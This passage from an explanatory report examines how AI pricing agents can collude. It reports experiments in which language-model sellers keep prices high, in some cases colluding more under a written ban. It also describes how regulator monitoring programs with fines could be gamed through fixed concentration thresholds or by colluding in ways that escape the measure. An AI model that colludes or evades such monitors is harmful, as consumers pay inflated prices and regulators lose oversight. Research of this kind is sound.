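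A weaker standard, such as no external regret, would not be enough. An agent has no external regret if no single action, played in every round, would have earned it more. Suppose two sellers have no costs, every buyer buys from one of them, and the Nash price is 2. Both sellers charge 10 in 99 percent of rounds and 1,000 in the same remaining 1 percent, so each earns 9.95 per round on average. A fixed price that undercuts 10 would earn about 7.06, and one that undercuts only 1,000 would earn about 9.92. Neither seller has external regret, although both always charge at least five times the Nash price. Nisan and Zerah use a construction like this to prove that agents with no external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices.

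The theorem does not limit how long prices take to fall, so they could stay high for a long time. It requires every seller to use a qualifying algorithm, and a firm may not want one that ignores the future. The guarantee is also weak when the price grid is coarse. For example, in the market-maker model of Cartea and colleagues, with a tick of 1 and a continuous equilibrium offer of 1, an offer two steps above equilibrium is 3.

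The theorem also doesn't rule out boundary exploits that don't depend on rivals. In the token shop, orders of $5 and $15 always earn more than any other whole-dollar order up to $20. A domination-avoiding buyer would therefore have to learn to place one of those two orders almost every time. Requiring such agents could reduce collusion while making rounding exploits more common.

### Warnings, damages and fines

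Nobody has proved that language-model sellers avoid dominated actions, so a regulator may have to influence them in other ways. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested three methods on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, using the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. The table gives the price index for the profit prompt, which led to higher prices than the other prompt.

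| Intervention | Price index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| Warning in the prompt that the market is monitored | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit | 0.08 |
| Third seller that charges random prices near the Nash level | −0.37 |

The damages grew with a seller's past overcharging and with the regulator's chance of detecting it. Sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the damages formula. To calculate the damages, the regulator needed to know the Nash and monopoly prices, which it would have to estimate in a real market. Overestimating the Nash price would let some overcharging go unpenalised, and underestimating it would penalise competitive sellers.

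The third seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers, so it added ordinary competition as well as disrupting coordination. The index for this version uses a lower Nash price to allow for the extra seller. Each version had only seven runs, all with one model, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with published rules that carried penalties. Pairs of firms run by language models chose how much of two products to make and could collude by dividing the products between them. A program monitored output and market shares. It could issue warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension.

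| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% |
| Published penalties | 5.6% |

Each version had 90 runs. The ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more severely with it than without it. Garra's warning seemed more effective, but the two results are hard to compare because the number of runs was small and the markets were different.

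The penalties follow a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $1,000 and the chance of a penalty is 25 percent, the penalty has to cost at least $4,000. The fines in the experiment didn't deter every firm. The program issued 427 of them, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning or penalty.

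The penalties also created new thresholds. One condition for relief from a fine was a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, of at most 0.65. Two firms that split a product's sales 77 to 23 would meet that condition while dividing much of the market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. The experiment may understate this problem, because the program and the researchers' measure of collusion both relied on concentration and specialisation. Firms that colluded in another way, such as by both making less of each product, could have appeared less collusive to both.

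### Certifying agents

A regulator could also require firms to certify their agents before using them. Garra cites research by Jason Hartline and colleagues on regulating pricing algorithms through audits. A certificate could cover either the algorithm or its behaviour.

Certifying an agent's algorithm works best when a theorem applies to it. For example, an auditor could check that an agent uses multiplicative weights and rely on the proof that this algorithm avoids dominated actions. The auditor would also need to check that the rest of the software doesn't override the algorithm.

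For a language-model agent, the auditor would have to test behaviour, and changing the prompt could make the results worthless. The certificate would therefore need to name the model version, the instructions and the market. If the auditor relied on past trades, it would also have to estimate what other prices would have earned, because sales records include only the results of prices the agent charged.

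Agents that keep learning need certificates that expire. In a fast market, they could learn in less than a day to keep prices high with new rivals, and an annual audit could miss this.

Certification could even make high prices more likely if it led firms to choose the same few approved agents. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, language-model sellers raised prices more when they shared an algorithm. A regulator should therefore test approved agents against copies of themselves as well as against each other, and track how many competitors in each market use the same one.
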